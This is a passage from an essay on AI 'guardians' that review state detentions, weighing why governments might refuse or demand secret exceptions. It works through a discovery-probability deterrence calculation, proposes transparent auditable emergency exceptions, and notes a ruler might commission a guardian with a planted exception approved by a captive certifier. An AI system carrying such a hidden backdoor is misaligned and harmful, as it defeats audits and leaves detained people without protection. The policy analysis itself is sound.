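Reciprocity gives states one reason to refuse exceptions. Suppose two rival countries sometimes arrest each other's citizens to use as leverage, and agree to submit all such arrests to one guardian. Each would like an exception for its own police, but would rather have no exceptions than one that only the other side can use. If a state gains 10 from an undiscovered exception and loses 30 if the agreement ends, planting one is worthwhile only if the chance of discovery is below 25 per cent. Inspectors can therefore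 deter cheating without being certain to catch it, but only if the other state is willing to end the agreement when they do.

Reciprocity protects the journalist much less, because the detention does not harm any foreign government. Protection at home depends more on politicians who expect to lose power. The legal scholar Tom Ginsburg has argued that parties which expect to lose elections create strong constitutional courts as insurance. A ruling party in that position might accept a guardian that has no exceptions, because the next interior minister could belong to the opposition.

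Other states could also make acceptance worthwhile by limiting police data sharing or extradition to countries whose guardians were trained with help from foreign experts. In MacAskill's draft, countries that keep to the project's rules would similarly get cheap access to AI and a share of the profits.

A government may also have a legitimate reason to want an exception, such as an emergency when no judge is available. The statute could allow the police to hold someone for 24 hours without a judge's approval, require them to record the reason, and have the guardian order release when the time runs out. Everyone could read that exception, and auditors could test it. If officials still insisted on a secret one, the other parties would have good reason to distrust its purpose.

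A ruler who expects to stay in office for life, and who needs little from other countries, has neither incentive. Such a ruler could refuse to have a guardian, or commission one with a planted exception and appoint a certifying body to approve it.
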